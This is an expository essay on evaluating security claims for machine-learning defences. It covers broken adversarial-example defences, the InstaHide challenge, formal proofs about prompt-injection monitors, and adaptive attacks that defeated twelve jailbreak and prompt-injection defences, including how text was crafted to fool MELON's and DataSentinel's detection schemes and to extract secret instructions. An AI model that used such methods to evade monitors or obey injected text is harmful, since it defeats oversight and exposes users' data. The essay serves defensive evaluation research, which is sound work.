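Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that proofs about classifiers usually cover a specific set of images, while users care about other images. They also say that if a defence relies on a secret, the defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and queries must reveal nothing about it. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. DataSentinel's random key seems to meet both conditions, but that detector's failure showed that the conditions don't test whether an attack needs the secret.

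Sometimes reading a paper is enough to show that its claim is false. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence, accepted at a leading security conference, for classifiers of handwritten digits. Its designers reported over 60% accuracy against an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. But this attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. The classifier then can't tell the images apart, so with ten equally common digits it can be right only 10% of the time.

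The designers also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave the image alone, so a competent attack never makes a classifier more accurate. A paper at the previous year's conference reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when allowed to change each pixel by up to 2.5, although no pixel can change by more than 1.

Carlini then changed one line of the 2024 defence's evaluation code, and the defence's accuracy fell to zero. The designers added a component that their paper hadn't described, but another one-line change defeated the revised defence. A third version also failed. Reading the paper had already shown that its numbers were wrong, and the code showed why. This kind of reading can rule out impossible claims, but a claim that passes may still be false.

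### Attacking the premise

A system can resist every attack a tester tries even if its theorem has a false premise, so the premise needs its own test. Choudhary and colleagues, for example, tested DataSentinel's premise on its own before attacking the whole system. For a vote among models, the equivalent test measures how often the models fail together. For private training, it is a privacy audit.

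Athalye and colleagues showed how often designers miss a false premise. They examined nine defences that a major machine-learning conference accepted in 2018 and circumvented seven. Standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the image most increases the classifier's error. The seven defences made this direction useless or hard to calculate, but images that fooled the classifier still existed.

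One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers tested an attack tuned to a few fixed patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set of patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues optimised an attack over the random patterns and reduced accuracy to zero.

In another case, the designers' own results showed that their direct attack was faulty. That attack, which had full access to the model, left it 80% accurate, but images made to fool a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%. Full access should never make an attacker weaker. A better direct attack reduced the accuracy to 30%.

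The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues turns such warnings into routine tests. Attacks should succeed more often when they can make larger changes, and accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the changes are large enough. If doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, the original attack stopped too early. Testers should also combine attacks image by image. If two attacks work on different halves of the images, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item.

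Adaptive attacks became standard soon afterwards. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no new defences were tested with them in 2017 and nearly all were by 2020. But designers often reused an attack tailored to an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, which helps explain why the original tests of the thirteen defences in that study were too weak.

### The twelve-defence study

Language-model researchers then repeated the earlier mistake of testing defences against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used four kinds of attack: a gradient-based method, a language model trained to write better attacks, a genetic search, and a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work and gave the attacker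 plenty of computing power.

| Defence | Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's task in the prompt | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | above 90% |
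| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| DataSentinel | Hidden key | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, similar to no defence |

Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. On a benchmark's fixed attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for the two defences in the top row and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

MELON's security depends on a different premise from the stated one. The method runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call in both runs. It supposedly works because the attacker doesn't know about the hidden request. In the first test the attacker didn't know, and 76% of attacks still succeeded. The failed premise was that hostile text would have the same effect whatever the user had asked for. Attackers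 who knew the method wrote text that had different effects in the two runs, much like the text that defeated DataSentinel.

The before-and-after comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because a fixed attack gets one attempt and an adaptive attacker gets many. But real attackers can also try repeatedly, so the near-zero rates were poor evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank those defences.

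On a subset of the tests, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the search. Nasr and colleagues also found that automatic graders can be fooled, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attacker's strength. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. More capable attacking models also did better. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the attacker used and the number of queries allowed.

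*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues found. On one small model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the best fixed attack and 41.8% for the best adaptive one. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Deep and colleagues attacked three leading models that had only their default protections and extracted every secret from the instructions of all three, within ten rounds for two of them.

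Testing monitors outside the model requires a different kind of attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol for testing systems such as Progent and CaMeL. The attacker knows the policy and may forge the labels that show where data came from, persuade the user to approve an action, or look for information that the monitor's decisions reveal. The protocol also records how often the system asks the user for approval, because each request is another chance to mislead the user.

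### Testing the test

When an attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, separate the two by planting a weakness and checking whether the attack finds it. For an image classifier, their test works as follows:

1. Take one test image. Generate some altered versions well inside the allowed distance and others exactly at its edge.
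2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer. Train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly.
3. Every altered image at the edge now gets a different label from the original, so at least one successful attack is certain to exist.
4. Run the designers' attack on this modified network and record whether it succeeds.
5. Try a similar number of random alterations. If they succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy to be informative.

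An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, including the error-correcting ensemble of Verma and Swami, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Two of the thirteen defences had never been broken before. For one of these, the designers' attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time, because part of the network kept changing during the attack. Correcting this and running the attack for longer raised the rate to 100% and reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

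The other was a detector whose designers had tested it with an attack that did not account for it. To catch this mistake, Zimmermann and colleagues add a reversed test in which the attacker has to trigger the detector instead of avoiding it. A new attack that accounted for the detector passed both tests and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the designers aimed a sound attack away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified network makes no mistakes. In the other, random alterations succeeded over 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Testers can adjust the difficulty, and Zimmermann and colleagues recommend lowering it until the attack passes. This leaves a lot to the tester's judgement, and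 the main safeguard is comparing the attack with random alterations.

Failing the test shows only that an attack is weak. Four improved attacks also failed it, although they had already broken the defences. An attack that passes may still miss other kinds of weakness.

The same idea should work outside image classification. A privacy auditor could plant a leak of one record in a program and check whether the audit detects it. In the tests of shuffled training described above, the weakest attacker missed every violation. A planted leak might have exposed that weakness in advance.

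### Public challenges

Designers and their own testers tend to share blind spots, so cryptographers publish challenges and invite strangers to break them. A machine-learning example is *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020), which is meant to let organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without revealing their images. It blends each private image with several others and then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values, never reusing a blend or a pattern of flips.

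The designers conjectured that recovering information about the images would take around Nᵏ⁻² steps, where N is the number of public images available for blending and k is the number of images in each blend. With ten million public images and k = 6, that is about 10²⁸ steps.

Huang and colleagues had themselves shown that such a count can overestimate the work an attack needs. Without the sign flips, trying every combination of public images would take about Nᵏ⁻¹ steps, or 10³⁵ in the example. But an attacker can identify the public images in a blend by comparing it with one public image at a time, because an image that is part of the blend resembles it more than other images do. This takes only about Nk steps, or 60 million. Huang and colleagues added the sign flips to stop this attack, but their new estimate still depended on the assumption that nobody would find another shortcut.

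The *InstaHide Challenge* consisted of 5,000 encrypted images made from 100 private ones. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. The challenge's leaderboard lists an attack from December 2020 that took two GPU hours and two CPU hours, after ten GPU hours of preparation. The attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of encrypted images (5,000³, or about 10¹¹) and doesn't depend on N. Another entry exploited a bug in the challenge data unrelated to the scheme's design.

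InstaHide also won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. Carlini called the award "a grave error" in *instahide disappointingly wins bell labs prize*. Other researchers later found that randomly altering the images before encryption defeats the first attack. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* describes a new attack that breaks this repaired version, so a repaired defence needs its own challenge.

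A successful attack on a challenge shows that the published parameters are insecure. An unbroken challenge is much weaker evidence of security, because perhaps nobody capable tried. An assessor should ask who took part, how long they spent and whether the challenge used the same parameters as the product. As with undetectable watermarks, it also helps to calculate how much computation the best known attack would need at those parameters.

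### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. It would catch errors like the one in the OAEP proof, but it can't check whether the definitions describe the real system.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, by Brijesh Dongol, illustrates both points. Its definitions and proofs are about 31,600 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection never lets the attacker tell apart two possible values of the user's data that the attacker couldn't tell apart with any input to the reference agent.

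Suppose an assistant is meant to send its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection causes a leak if it makes the assistant also send the owner's password reset code, but not if it only makes the assistant send the calendar, because an ordinary request would have done the same.

The main theorem concerns a monitor that permanently removes every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text. The agent is then secure however the model interprets the text, provided that each injection makes a single call and that when the model follows an injection doesn't depend on the user's data. Dongol also proves or refutes the security of 25 small example agents. In one, the monitor removes the tools after the agent has read the untrusted text but before it reads a secret, which is too late because the agent's memory may already hold something sensitive.

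An agent can meet the definition of security even if it leaks far more than the reference agent does. Suppose the reference agent lets the attacker guess a four-digit code and replies "yes" or "no", so one guess reveals very little. If an injection makes the real agent send the whole code, it still meets the definition, because for any two codes there is a guess to the reference agent that would have told them apart. Dongol points this out and defines a stricter version. A proof assistant would accept a correct proof about either version, so a person has to decide which one the user needs. A monitor that blocks every call also meets the original definition, though it is useless.

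The theorems also depend on seven conditions that the running system must meet. For example, the model must have no access to tools except through the monitor, and a new session must erase everything the model retains from untrusted text. The attacker must also be unable to see what the agent does internally, and displaying a reply could violate this if the reply loads an image from the attacker's server. An assessor can test these conditions with ordinary security methods. The proofs don't cover injections that make an agent do something harmful without leaking data, or agents whose model chooses every call.

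### Are worst-case attackers realistic?

Some security specialists think this work focuses on the wrong attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals prefer simple tricks and that companies are right to deal with those first. They looked through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022 and found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool it. The attackers had blurred, cropped, stretched or omitted company logos, and nothing suggested that they had calculated gradients.

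The sample contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so the analysts would never have seen a malicious page that the detector confidently classified as benign. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can be sure how an attacker made a given page.

Evidence about the effort attacks take is useful to an assessor. In a competition to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, four teams achieved a perfect score. The winners used only 320 queries, but needed two people and 42 days. One person finished in 12 days with 608 queries. A theorem that limits queries may therefore limit something that matters little to the attacker. However, Facebook's spam defences start by blocking automated activity, which makes attacks that need thousands of queries harder.

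Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge. Their advice is about how companies should spend money, not how to judge whether a theorem is true. If a vendor claims security against every attacker, one expensive attack refutes the claim. The vendor can instead claim security against attackers with a stated budget, which may be all the customer needs.

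Carlini and colleagues give another reason for testing the worst case. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a billion trials, but someone looking for the failure may find it. The objection is also weaker for language models, because an attack that needs little computation may be a paragraph of ordinary prose, and the human participants in the twelve-defence study succeeded without calculating anything.

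### "Three diverse models, so one chance in a billion"

Suppose a vendor sells a filter made of three language models from different companies. In the vendor's tests, each model missed 3 of 3,000 hostile texts, and no text got past all three. The vendor multiplies the three miss rates of 1/1,000 and advertises a one-in-a-billion chance that a hostile text gets through.

Restating the claim reveals three problems. The calculation applies only if the system blocks a text whenever any model flags it. If the system takes a majority vote, the failure rate is about one in 330,000 even if the models fail independently. Each model's miss rate is also uncertain. With 3 misses in 3,000, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, and three independent models with miss rates at the upper end would fail together about once in 40 million texts. Finally, it is unclear from the claim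 who chooses the texts.

The claim assumes that the two models fail independently, but the vendor's data barely test this. Only three texts got past the first model. Even if the second model caught all three, it could still miss up to 63% of such texts, at 95% confidence. An assessor needs many more texts that get past the first model, and can find them by running an adaptive search against that model alone.

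Suppose the search finds 300 texts that pass the first model. If the models failed independently, the second would miss 0.3 of these on average. Suppose it instead misses 30, and the third model misses 15 of those 30. If the vendor's hostile texts behave similarly, the joint failure rate is 1/1,000 × 15/300, or one in 20,000, which is 50,000 times the advertised rate. This is a rough estimate, because the search may have found unusual texts. But each of the 15 texts got past the whole system and will probably do so again.

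If the search had found nothing, the assessor would need to test the search. One way is to modify all three models so that they pass any text with a particular hidden property, then check whether the search finds that property. A public challenge could bring in other attackers, but its result would no longer apply once one of the three companies updated its model.

A proof assistant would be more useful for checking the code that combines the verdicts than for checking the vendor's multiplication, which was never in doubt. For example, it could verify that the system doesn't let a text through when one model fails to reply.

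The vendor could then advertise two results that the tests support. None of 3,000 hostile texts of the listed types got past all three models, so all three together miss fewer than about 0.1% of such texts. An adaptive search with a stated number of queries did find 15 texts that got past all three.
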